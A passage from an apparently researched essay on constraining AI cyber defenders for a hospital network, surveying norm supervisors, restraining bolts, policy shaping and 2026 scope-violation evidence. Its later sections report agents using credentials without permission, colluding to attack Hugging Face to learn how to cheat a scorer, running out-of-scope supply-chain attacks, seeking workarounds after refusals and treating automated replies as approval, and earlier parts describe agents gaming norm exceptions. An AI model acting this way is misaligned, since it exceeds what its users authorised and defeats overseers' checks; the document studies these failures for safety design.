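Neufeld combined this with the game score using two methods already described for multi-objective training: a weighted sum and a ranking that puts compliance first.

Neufeld proved that the size of the punishment doesn't affect which policies comply best. If the punishment for each violation is 10 points instead of 1, every policy's compliance total is ten times as large, so the order stays the same. However, a weighted sum still needs a weight large enough that violations don't increase the total, so the designer has to choose the weight instead of the punishment.

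The first test used a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost. The norms required the agent to be "benevolent", defined eating a person as not benevolent, and counted the blue ghost as a person. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. The two ways of combining the rewards gave identical results.

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
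|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score only | No | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Game score and compliance | No | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Game score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0.000 |
| Game score and compliance | Yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

Adding the supervisor to an agent that had never learned the norms prevented every violation but reduced its score to almost nothing. With training on the norms alone, the agent still committed about one violation per seven games. Combining the two worked best, which is good evidence for using both, at least in a game this small.

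Neufeld also tested the agent in the larger maze, where it estimated each action's value from a few features instead of storing a value for every state. The weighted sum worked well, but when compliance took priority, the agent stayed at its starting point, where it could never break a norm.

The larger maze also showed that an agent can't learn an exception unless it can recognise when the exception applies. When Neufeld gave the agent permission to eat the blue ghost, it still avoided both ghosts because its features did not distinguish their colours. With separate features for each ghost, it ate an average of 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. A defender would likewise need some signal of whether an intrusion threatens patients, which a CAGE 2 agent lacks.

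The method also fails with contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose the agent can keep the server connected, isolate it and notify clinicians, or isolate it silently. It should keep the server connected, but if it doesn't, it should at least notify the clinicians. The theory assumes that the agent can take only one action at a time, so the duty to keep the server connected makes both kinds of isolation equally forbidden. Both receive the same punishment, so the agent has no reason to notify anyone.

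In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) addresses this by counting violations. A violation occurs when the theorem prover can derive that something is obligatory but can't derive that it is true. Isolation with notice then counts as one violation and silent isolation as two, so the agent learns to prefer the first.

### Restraining bolts

Another approach turns each norm into a small state machine that tracks whether the agent has complied. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes one such method, named after the devices that restrict droids in *Star Wars*. A restraining bolt contains temporal logic formulas, each with its own reward, and can use information that the agent doesn't have.

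In one example, a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party can detect where guests are but not their ages. A separate program, called a restraining bolt, has the ages and gives the robot extra reward for serving each guest exactly one drink and one snack without giving alcohol to minors. This rule is written as a logical formula, which the bolt converts into an automaton, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. The bolt then sends the robot its current stage, which adds the memory that an ordinary reward lacks, so standard learning algorithms still work.

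In the hospital, one automaton could have the stages "server connected", "interrupted, clinicians not yet notified" and "clinicians notified". Someone other than the agent's developer could write it, and it could use the surgical schedule without giving the agent patients' details. But the agent can't learn which days are dangerous if neither its observations nor the automaton's stage is related to the schedule. De Giacomo and colleagues claim only that the agent will conform as far as possible.

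Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that rewarding compliance can backfire when a norm is conditional. An agent complies with "if you interrupt the server, notify clinicians" at every step in which it doesn't interrupt the server, so it can collect more rewards by prolonging the episode. Their example is a merchant who gathers goods to sell at a market, must not take wood from trees and may meet bandits on the way. With a typical discount factor of 0.9, the reward for compliance had to exceed 103.1 points per step to stop the merchant from taking wood, but it had to be below 60.0 to stop the merchant from staying among the bandits to collect more rewards, so no value worked. A defender could gain from the same kind of delay if its episodes end when it removes the attacker, but not if they always last 100 steps.

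They therefore reversed the method and penalized violations instead. After 5,000 practice episodes in each case, the merchant handled three kinds of norm:

- **A duty after a breach.** Entering a dangerous area cost 5 points, and failing to surrender goods during an attack there cost 120. The merchant surrendered its goods in an area it was forced to cross, then avoided the next dangerous area.
- **An exception.** Taking wood cost 100 points, but the merchant got the 100 points back if it had no wood yet. It took wood once.
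- **A deadline.** Failing to reach the market by sunset cost 50 points, and the merchant chose a faster but less profitable route.

The automaton also has to reset after a violation. Otherwise the agent would receive the same penalty whether or not it entered a second dangerous area. A hospital agent that had already interrupted the server that night would similarly have no reason to avoid doing so again.

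Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan set the penalties by trial and error. In the hospital example, suppose interrupting the server adds k points to the penalty unless an intrusion threatens patients. Without a threat, setting k to 7 would raise the total penalty for isolation to 15, which is enough to rule it out. When there is a threat, the extra penalty disappears and the threshold returns to 0.5. The exception therefore works as intended, but the original penalties for harm still determine when the agent uses it.

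### Stakeholders and norm avoidance

These systems all start from a set of norms that someone has already agreed on. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) instead starts from stakeholders who may disagree, such as a system's user, its manufacturer and the police. It compares the learning agent to Pinocchio, who pursues rewards, and the agent's advisers to Jiminy Cricket, who acts as Pinocchio's conscience.

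The pipeline, called π-NoCCHIO, gives each stakeholder an adviser that supplies arguments about whether a norm applies. For the records server, "surgeons need the records" supports the prohibition on interrupting it. "An intruder is changing prescriptions" is a reason to set the prohibition aside, while "the wards have a verified paper copy" could undermine that reason and restore the prohibition. A judging component determines which arguments survive and whether the agent has broken a norm. The agent learns from both this feedback and the reward for its main task.

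A separate algorithm extracts arguments and the relationships between them from data, which could reduce how much people have to write by hand. Alcaraz tested it on several datasets against a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Tests of the agent itself used four versions of Taxi, a simple driving environment, and measured both reward and violations during training. An algorithm that learns from a hospital's past decisions might still copy the mistakes and disagreements in them.

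Alcaraz also studies norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms much as it might hack a reward. Exceptions create opportunities for this. Suppose the penalty for interrupting the server is 7 points, and it disappears once an intrusion threatens patients. If waiting would let the intruder reach the wards' systems but add less than 7 units of harm, the agent would earn more by waiting until it was permitted to isolate the server. Patients would be worse off, even though the agent never broke the prohibition. The underlying weakness, described by Neufeld (2022), is that an agent whose own actions created a conflict between norms goes unpunished as long as it follows the higher-ranked one. The thesis proposes ways to mitigate norm avoidance and tests them in scenarios that differ in whether the agent or something else disables the norm.

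### From games to networks

The party robot, Pac-Man, merchant and taxi experiments show that agents can learn norms with exceptions and deadlines. However, none of these researchers tested a network defender, and in the environments they used, agents have few actions and the relevant facts are usually clear.

On a network, writing the norms would take both lawyers and engineers, because a lawyer may not know which commands interrupt a service. Missing definitions are dangerous. Neufeld (2024) gives the example of a norm against violating patients' privacy and a definition under which opening a certain file counts as a violation. Without that definition, a prover would not flag a security agent that opened the file to look for malware. Alcaraz acknowledges that users often have to write the norms by hand, and that finding every exception is even harder. Even in Pac-Man, Hatschka and colleagues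 needed many constraints to express simple duties. The advantage of written norms is that hospital staff can see which one blocked an action and challenge it.

Open terms such as "excessive" are a bigger obstacle. The prover requires a true-or-false input on whether an intrusion threatens patients, but the agent has only a probability. The designer could define any alert with p̂ of at least 0.5 as a threat, but this would reproduce the earlier shield and its vulnerability to bad estimates and manipulated scores. "Excessive" would need a similar definition, and "quickly" would need a number of minutes. Defeasible rules don't remove the need for these thresholds, because a rule that holds "typically" has the same force whether it fails once in ten cases or once in a thousand.

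Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues dealt with uncertainty in Pac-Man by treating any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as a violation. This works when the norms protect only ghosts. In a hospital, isolating a server could cut off a surgeon, and leaving it connected could let an intruder through. If the norms forbade both risks, this approach would rule out every action whenever an alert was uncertain, and the agent would have to choose by counting violations.

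Proof time is probably manageable once the agent is running. In Hatschka and colleagues' Pac-Man comparison, the original supervisor averaged 10.1 seconds under the norm against eating any ghosts, apparently for a whole game, and their version averaged 6.7. A won game lasts at least 100 moves, so each check took roughly a tenth of a second or less. The time to reach conclusions grows only in proportion to the size of the theory. But when no action complies, the supervisor has to score all of them, and a CAGE 2 defender has 145 actions to Pac-Man's five.

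Training is more demanding, because checking the four million decisions in one of Le and Stadler's training runs at a tenth of a second each would add more than four days. Neufeld (2024) proposes replacing the prover with a filter computed in advance, and restraining bolts require only a table lookup to find the next stage. Both methods save time by fixing the norms beforehand, so if the hospital changed a norm, it would have to rebuild the filter or table, and an agent that had learned the old norm through its reward would need retraining.

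## Changing a trained defender's priorities during an incident

An agent that learned its priorities through its reward keeps them until someone retrains it, which can take hours. That is too slow during an attack, when the best priorities may depend on the intrusion. Suppose a hospital trained its defender mainly to keep the records server running. That works well against an attacker who wants to shut the server down. But if the attacker is copying psychiatric records, the hospital may prefer to take the server offline and use paper notes for a few hours, because it can never undo a leak.

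The hospital could train several policies in advance and switch between them. O'Driscoll and colleagues tried this with two policies from their multi-objective experiment, one trained only for defence and one only for users' access. They swapped the policies halfway through a 512-step episode, and the defender's behaviour changed accordingly. They suggest that a controller could choose the policy using intelligence about likely attacks and users' current needs. However, the hospital could switch only to priorities it had anticipated.

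Mujtaba and colleagues instead keep one trained policy and adjust its action probabilities while it runs, a technique called policy shaping. They steer the defender towards one of three standard goals of information security: confidentiality (keeping data from people who have no right to see it), integrity (preventing unauthorized changes to data) and availability (keeping services running for legitimate users).

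### Mixing two policies

The shaped policy is a weighted average of two others:

π(a | o) = (1 − α) × π_RL(a | o) + α × π_align(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability of taking action a after observing o. The policy π_RL learned from the reward, π_align favours the chosen goal, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The effect is the same as tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide which of the two policies acts.

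The alignment policy needs no trial and error. At each step, the program works out its probabilities as follows:

1. It scores each action by how much it would contribute to the goal in the next step, counting only the servers that matter for that goal.
2. It measures the distance between that score and the best attainable one.
3. It gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−distance), so actions closer to the target are more likely.

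For the hospital's records server, an action's confidentiality score is the share of intrusions it stops. The last column shows what happens if the designer multiplies every score by ten.

| Action | Score | Distance | Probability | Probability with scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | 0.95 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Remove | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Monitor | 0 | 0.95 | 0.18 | below 0.01 |

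At p = 0.4, an agent trained to minimize expected harm always removes the suspect process. With α at 0.5, the shaped agent would isolate the server 24% of the time with the original scores and 49% with the larger ones. The effect of α therefore depends on the units of the scores, which someone must also choose.

Mujtaba and colleagues also built an adaptive version that sets α to 1 when the defender observes that the attacker is currently disrupting any server that matters for the chosen goal, and to 0 otherwise. The defender therefore switches between the policies and never mixes them, and an auditor could easily check why it switched.

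### Counting hits on critical servers

The experiments build on a measure of resilience from Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*. Their example is a payroll system with three critical servers. Employees log in through an authentication server, submit their hours on a web front end and retrieve payslips from a database. Each time step in which the attacker disrupts one of these servers counts as a hit, and the resilience drop over a period is

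Σ (weight of goal i) × Σ (hits on server j) × (cost of a hit on server j for goal i)

where the sums run over the three goals and the three servers. Hits on the authentication server and the database harm confidentiality, hits on the authentication server and the front end harm integrity, and hits on any of the three harm availability. Dividing by the largest possible drop gives a number between 0 and 1.

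Suppose that in ten steps the attacker hits the database three times and the front end twice, and every relevant cost is 1. This counts as 3 hits to confidentiality, 2 to integrity and 5 to availability. Mujtaba and colleagues use weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the drop is 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.2 out of a possible 10, or 0.32. They attribute these weights to Cadet and colleagues, whose preprint instead uses either equal weights or 0.8 for availability and 0.1 for each of the others. Equal weights would give a drop of 0.33, and the availability weights would give 0.45. Cadet and colleagues intend operators to choose weights that suit their priorities.

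The measure counts only disruption caused by the attacker. If the defender takes the database offline to restore it, the outage doesn't count toward the resilience drop, even under availability.

### Results in the original network

Mujtaba and colleagues added the three critical servers to CAGE 2, for a total of 16 machines, and removed them from the standard reward, so a defender trained on that reward alone has no incentive to protect them. The researchers trained five such defenders from different random starting points and tested each setting over 100 episodes of 200 steps.

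The researchers compared policy shaping with the usual alternative, which adds a bonus of λ points to the reward during training whenever an action improves the chosen goal. The table shows average results for confidentiality against an attacker that wanders through the network looking for the critical servers. The alignment score is the fraction of steps in which the defender chose an action the researchers classify as aligned with the goal.

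| Defender | Alignment score | Points lost | Resilience drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0.00 | 3,199 | 0.61 |
| Standard reward | 0.00 | 588 | 0.61 |
| Training bonus, λ = 3 | 0.90 | 723 | 0.27 |
| Shaping, α = 0.5 | 0.53 | 991 | 0.29 |
| Shaping, α = 1 | 1.00 | 3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive shaping | 0.52 | 970 | 0.28 |

Every form of alignment cut the resilience drop by more than half. The training bonus was the best choice here, since it protected the critical servers as well as full shaping did and lost only a fifth as many points. Full shaping lost more points than a defender that only monitored the network, because it neglected everything except the critical servers. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubled the alignment score and nearly quadrupled the points lost, but reduced the resilience drop only from 0.29 to 0.27.

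The adaptive version scored about the same as a fixed α of 0.5. Mujtaba and colleagues summarize the scores as roughly 0.52 for the adaptive version and 0.51 for the fixed one, although their detailed results put the fixed version at 0.52 or 0.53. The advantage of switching is clearer when nobody is attacking the critical servers. Against an attacker that targeted only the rest of the network, the adaptive defender lost 731 points, about the same as the 729 lost by the defender with the standard reward. A fixed α of 0.5 lost 804, and full shaping lost 2,964. The adaptive defender also did better than the fixed setting against an attacker that knew the layout and went directly for confidential data. Its resilience dropped by 0.17, compared with 0.28 for the fixed setting, and it lost fewer points.

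### Results in larger networks

The researchers then trained new defenders on networks of 31, 46 and 61 machines, with longer episodes and more critical servers. The table shows alignment scores against the wandering attacker, averaged over the three goals.

| Machines | Training bonus, λ = 3 | Shaping, α = 1 | Shaping, α = 0.5 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
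| 31 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 46 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 61 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The training bonus became much less effective as the network grew. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect the bonus becomes too rare, relative to the rest of the reward, for the agent to learn from it. They used the same training settings for the bonus as for the standard reward, so better tuning might have helped. A hospital network has far more than 61 machines, so this decline is a concern for anyone who plans to put ethical terms in the reward.

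However, the collapse was less severe for confidentiality than its alignment score suggests. With 61 machines, the confidentiality bonus produced an alignment score of only 0.06, yet the resilience drop was 0.35, compared with 0.61 for the standard reward and 0.31 for full shaping. The defender protected confidential data fairly well while taking very few of the actions that count as aligned. For availability, the collapse was complete, with an alignment score of 0.00 and no improvement in resilience.

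Shaping for availability protected the critical servers in the largest network, reducing the resilience drop from 0.61 to 0.08, but it led to much larger losses elsewhere. The adaptive defender lost 17,074 points, compared with 9,248 for one that only monitored. A defender with full shaping lost 47,764, or about 96 per step. The published reward formula can't produce a loss that large, because a defender could lose at most 72 points per step even if all 61 machines counted as compromised servers. The simulator probably applies other penalties, which makes these losses hard to interpret.

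### The delay before switching

The adaptive rule changes the defender's priorities only after the attacker has disrupted a critical server. The defender sees the disruption one step later, and until then it follows a policy that ignores the critical servers.

The harm from a one-step delay depends on the goal. An outage ends when the defender restores the server, but restoring a database can't retrieve records that the attacker has already copied. The resilience measure counts each as one hit. In a real network the delay could also be much longer, because an attacker who copies records quietly may never trigger an alert, leaving α at 0.

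Mujtaba and colleagues propose raising α at early signs of an intrusion. Results from Cadet and colleagues suggest that acting early is worthwhile. One of their defenders, which had to choose a recovery action as soon as it found evidence of a compromise, suffered an average of 29 hits per episode. Another, which followed the same rule but also placed decoys on machines beforehand, suffered an average of 2. But an earlier trigger would also respond to more false alarms, so the hospital would have to choose a threshold, as it does for isolating the server.

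An attacker could also exploit the rule by targeting the web front end, setting α to 1 and drawing the defender away from the operational server. Mujtaba and colleagues didn't test such an attacker.

### Whether this counts as ethical alignment

Two of the most striking results follow largely from how the researchers defined the alignment score. The alignment policy chooses actions using scores for the chosen goal, and the alignment score counts actions that serve that same goal. A score near 1.00 at every network size therefore shows that the program works as designed, but it doesn't show that the goal is good. The defender with the standard reward scores 0, so choosing between the two policies with a fair coin toss must give a score of about 0.5, as the researchers found.

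A perfect score doesn't guarantee better protection either. When the researchers shaped the defender for integrity in the networks of 46 and 61 machines, it scored 1.00, but the resilience drop was 0.59 and 0.61, the same as with the standard reward. The weights probably explain this. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a hit on the authentication server adds 1 to the drop, a hit on the database 0.8 and a hit on the front end 0.4. Shaping for integrity leaves the database exposed, while shaping for confidentiality leaves only the front end exposed. If the attacker moves to the exposed server, each hit therefore adds twice as much to the drop under integrity shaping. With equal weights, hits on the two servers would add the same amount, and confidentiality would lose most of its apparent advantage.

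The three goals are operational, and Mujtaba and colleagues describe them as stand-ins for broader human objectives. They overlap with ethics, since confidentiality protects patients' privacy and availability keeps treatment going. But they don't distinguish a psychiatric record from a cafeteria menu, or a service that surgeons need from one that nobody is using. They also leave out people outside the network, and the method doesn't include a check for whether a milder action would be enough. Full shaping (α = 1) removes one ethical consideration, the standard reward's penalty for restorations, because the policy that learned from that penalty no longer has any influence.

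An earlier test of the method used goals closer to ordinary morality. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents playing text adventures, with classifiers that predicted whether an action involved wrongs such as killing or deception. Results are averages over ten games, and an agent choosing actions at random would score 100 for violations.

| Agent | Share of available points | Ethical violations |
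|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7% | 162 |
| Same agent, shaped with α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 |
| Trained with a penalty for predicted harm | 27.7% | 106 |

Shaping reduced violations slightly more than the penalty did, but the agent lost almost half its points, while the penalty barely reduced its score. As in the small network, training worked better when the designers knew the priorities in advance. Agents steered away from killing also tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offered a lesser wrong as the alternative.

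Mixing probabilities does not forbid any action the way a shield does. Suppose the trained policy takes some unacceptable action 20% of the time. With α at 0.9, the shaped policy still takes it at least 2% of the time, so over 200 such steps the chance of it happening at least once is at least 98%. Even at α = 1, when the alignment policy alone sets the probabilities, every action keeps some probability. To rule an action out, a hospital would need to add a shield that checks the final choice.

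### Who may set α

Mujtaba and colleagues expect human operators to adjust α during deployment, and Cadet and colleagues leave the choice of weights to the network's defenders. An analyst on duty can see the attack and respond quickly. But moving α from 0 to 1 can change which patients are harmed, and a security analyst has no special authority or knowledge to decide whether a leak is worse than a delayed operation. The US standards agency NIST (2025) recommends integrating incident response across an organization's operations, which supports involving people outside the security team.

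The setting also needs protection from misuse. In the text adventures, Mujtaba and colleagues took agents trained with the penalty for harm and shaped them towards violations. Killing, deception and intended harm rose almost to the level of agents trained without the penalty. They present this as useful when the trained values turn out to be wrong. On a hospital network, however, an intruder who gained control of α and the target could turn the defender against its original purpose without retraining it.

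A hospital could have clinical managers, privacy officers and patients' representatives approve a few profiles in advance, each with a goal, a range for α and a time limit. During an incident the analyst would choose among the profiles, and the system would record who made each change and why. The approvers couldn't judge α = 0.5 from the number alone, because in the earlier example it meant isolating the server on either 24% or 49% of alerts. The hospital would have to simulate each profile first and show them the results in terms they could compare, such as hours without access to records and the number of records exposed.

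## Written rules for security agents built on language models

The hospital can give a security agent built on a large language model its rules in ordinary sentences, such as "respond proportionately and stay within authorised scope". A clinical manager can judge a rule written this way, whereas she needs a simulation to judge α = 0.5. A large language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text and then, usually through reinforcement learning, to carry out tasks. Connected to tools such as a command line, it can read alerts, remove processes and isolate servers.

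### What reading the rule solves

Unlike a CAGE 2 defender, a language model can use information that has no predefined input. It could read the surgical schedule, the wards' plan for outages and a nurse's message that the paper copies are ready. It could recognise that blocking every port on the records server counts as interrupting the server, even if no definition covers that case. It can also apply words such as "excessive" and "quickly" without a numerical definition.

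The agent's behaviour still implies a penalty for isolation, c. The hospital can find it by presenting simulated alerts at different probabilities, p, and noting when the agent starts isolating the server. In the original example, isolation beat removal when p exceeded (c − 1)/14, so an agent that starts isolating at p = 0.3 behaves as if c were 5.2, and one that starts at 0.7 behaves as if c were 10.8. Both are compatible with "Respond proportionately", so managers who approve that sentence haven't approved a particular value of c, which depends largely on how the developer trained the model.

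### How a written principle enters training

Developers don't rely on the instruction alone. They also train the model to follow written principles, typically like this:

1. The model works through a practice task, such as a suspicious login on a simulated network, and produces a transcript of its reasoning and actions.
2. A grader, often another language model, compares the transcript with the written principles and gives it a score.
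3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, usually alongside a reward for completing the task.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes training that starts from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI trains the model on many varied examples of how the Spec's principles apply, and penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions during training. The card's short account of this training doesn't explain how the grading weighs staying in scope against finishing the task.

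That weighting can determine whether the model learns to obey. Suppose stopping an intrusion earns 10 points, and leaving the authorised scope always gives a 90% chance of success. The grader penalises 90% of violations, but also mistakenly penalises 20% of the attempts that stay in scope. Giving up scores zero. The table shows the average score for each choice, using these invented numbers.

| Chance of success within scope | Stay in scope, penalty 5 | Leave scope, penalty 5 | Stay in scope, penalty 12 | Leave scope, penalty 12 |
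|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | −1.8 |
| 10% | 0.0 | 4.5 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| 0% | −1.0 | 4.5 | −2.4 | −1.8 |

With a penalty of 5, training favours staying in scope on ordinary tasks but going out of scope on hard or impossible ones. A penalty of 12 removes the incentive to go out of scope, but it also makes giving up the best choice on hard tasks, where the agent could have stopped one intrusion in ten by permitted means. If the grader never penalized permitted work, attempting hard tasks within scope would again be better than giving up.

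Language models make mistakes of this kind when they review transcripts. The evaluation organization METR used them to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from a hacking incident, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the models often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to private code under an innocent description. The first model to review this did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive, and another suggested that the concern was overstated because other agents had approved the change. These models weren't grading for training, but a grader with the same weakness would reward violations that came with a good explanation.

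A model may also behave differently because it is being graded. OpenAI looked for signs of this in the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts. Reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring increased slightly during Astra's training, by an amount that varied between datasets. If good behaviour depends on such reasoning, the model may stop behaving well on a network where it sees no sign of a grader.

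OpenAI's most relevant test for everyday work used 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. The company had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last part of each task with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (about one in 1,600) and 73 of Sol's (about one in 740) as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it.

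In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking, Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A security agent investigating an alert could easily invade privacy in this way. OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding mainly to eagerness to finish and to reading instructions too permissively, treating anything not explicitly prohibited as allowed. The model can interpret "authorised scope" much more broadly than the hospital intended.

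The possibility of being in a test appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which it appeared in either model's reasoning, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come only from recognising tests, although a model could recognise a test without writing that it had.

### Permission checks on tools

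Deployed systems also restrict an agent's actions with controls outside the model. The simplest restriction is to withhold access. An agent without credentials for the billing server can't restart it, however broadly it interprets its instructions. Developers also run agents in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems.

Codex adds a check called Auto-review, in which a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. It blocks those it classifies as unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI tested how agents responded to such refusals. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of cases, mostly by repeating a similar command, while Astra never did. In a second test, where the environment itself refused access or displayed a warning, Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. OpenAI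 built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on them.

A written confirmation policy lists actions, such as purchases and certain messages, that the agent must get the user's approval for before taking. OpenAI tested the policy on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often the agents caused selected kinds of harm.

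| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data taken or exposed | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The written policy reduced these outcomes much more for Sol than for Astra, which already caused few of them. It worked best for transactions, one of the actions it explicitly covers. Service disruption, the category closest to isolating a server, was rare with or without the policy. The slight increases under the policy may be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that a confirmation policy prevents disruption.

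Waiting for approval during an attack can cause harm. At p = 0.6, the expected harm is 24 units if the agent monitors the hospital server until someone answers, and 9.2 if it isolates the server. If the agent may remove the suspect process while it waits, the expected harm is 10.6 even if nobody answers. The hospital could therefore authorise removal in advance and require approval for isolation.

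OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes another layer, monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity. Its value depends on how quickly it works. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training on 20 September 2026. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. If a hospital took that long to reverse a mistaken isolation, a single incident would exceed the earlier limit of two hours per month without records on the wards.

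### Scope violations in 2026

Most of the 2026 evidence on scope comes from tests in which developers or evaluators switched off the safeguards that normally block cyber attacks and asked agents to attack a target. The results therefore show how well models obey written limits under pressure, but they don't directly measure how deployed defenders behave.

The largest case began in July, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. According to METR, the instructions allowed only one method for each task and warned that any other would fail. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's targets can't be beaten with that method. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concludes that their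 main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but joined anyway, partly because they expected the results to help other agents cheat. This resembles the last row of the training example, where an agent can earn a reward only by breaking the rules. However, METR didn't investigate how training produced the behaviour, and its account relies heavily on the error-prone reviewers described above. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

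Unclear instructions may also have contributed to violations in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI ran seven models on simulated networks, 122 times in total, and gave them real internet access for downloading tools. OpenAI reports that Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside the simulation. The instructions listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet, which AISI identifies as a possible cause.

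AISI then designed a test for this kind of failure and published the results on 28 September. The agents were given difficult hacking tasks on which earlier attempts had failed, and they had what looked like accidental internet access. The outside targets were simulated too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, which harms people by tampering with software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

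More explicit instructions made a large difference. The OpenAI system card, published earlier in September, gives a different count of AISI's results, in which Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access and 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more clearly ruled it out. This strongly supports listing an agent's authorised scope in detail, but doing so doesn't provide the guarantee that a correct shield offers. If each run had an independent 0.4% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 200 runs would be about 55%.

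In a group of runs chosen because violations were likely, Astra considered scope in its reasoning every time, so its failures didn't come from overlooking the rule. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes concluded an action was out of scope but went ahead because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Astra also often asked for permission, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A hospital agent could make the same mistake with a privacy officer's out-of-office message, so the permission check should accept approval only through a channel where the agent can't decide for itself what counts as approval.

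Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it recognised that the target was not real, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

In one of OpenAI's own tests, the same two models ranked in the opposite order. The company placed an off-limits target near extremely hard hacking tasks. Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never attacked it. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that Astra will respect every boundary, and AISI's results support the warning. A hospital would need to test an agent on the hospital's own systems and rules, because a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

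Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing difficult tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes continued without asking permission and was less reliable in explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described how hard it is to keep an agent in scope while letting it push through obstacles. The training example has the same trade-off, since the higher penalty stopped violations but also made giving up the best choice on hard tasks. OpenAI had not yet established the cause of GPT-6.1's behavior.

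In a newer AISI test, published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test measured attack skill with the safeguards off, so it doesn't settle whether later models keep to their scope better. It also showed how a boundary outside the model can fail, because a misconfigured router gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. A permission check on a hospital network could fail through the same kind of mistake, even if the model never misread its instructions.

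### A language model that only gives advice

A hospital could avoid putting a language model in charge of its network by using one only to train a conventional defender. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, did this in CAGE 1 and CAGE 2. The method works as follows:

1. The defender practises with proximal policy optimisation. The program saves situations in which a compromise has just spread to another machine.
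2. At intervals, a language model receives up to 20 recent examples, with the defender's action and whether the reward then improved or worsened.
3. The language model recommends an action for each machine it discusses. In CAGE 2 it can choose only Analyse, Remove or Restore.
4. When the defender takes a recommended or related action in such a situation, the program adds a bonus to its reward.
5. After training, the researchers discard the language model, and the defender acts alone.

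The new reward is r + 0.01 × w, where r is the original reward and w is a weight of at most 1. The recommended action has a weight of 1. When they are not the recommended action, Restore, Remove and Analyse have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15.

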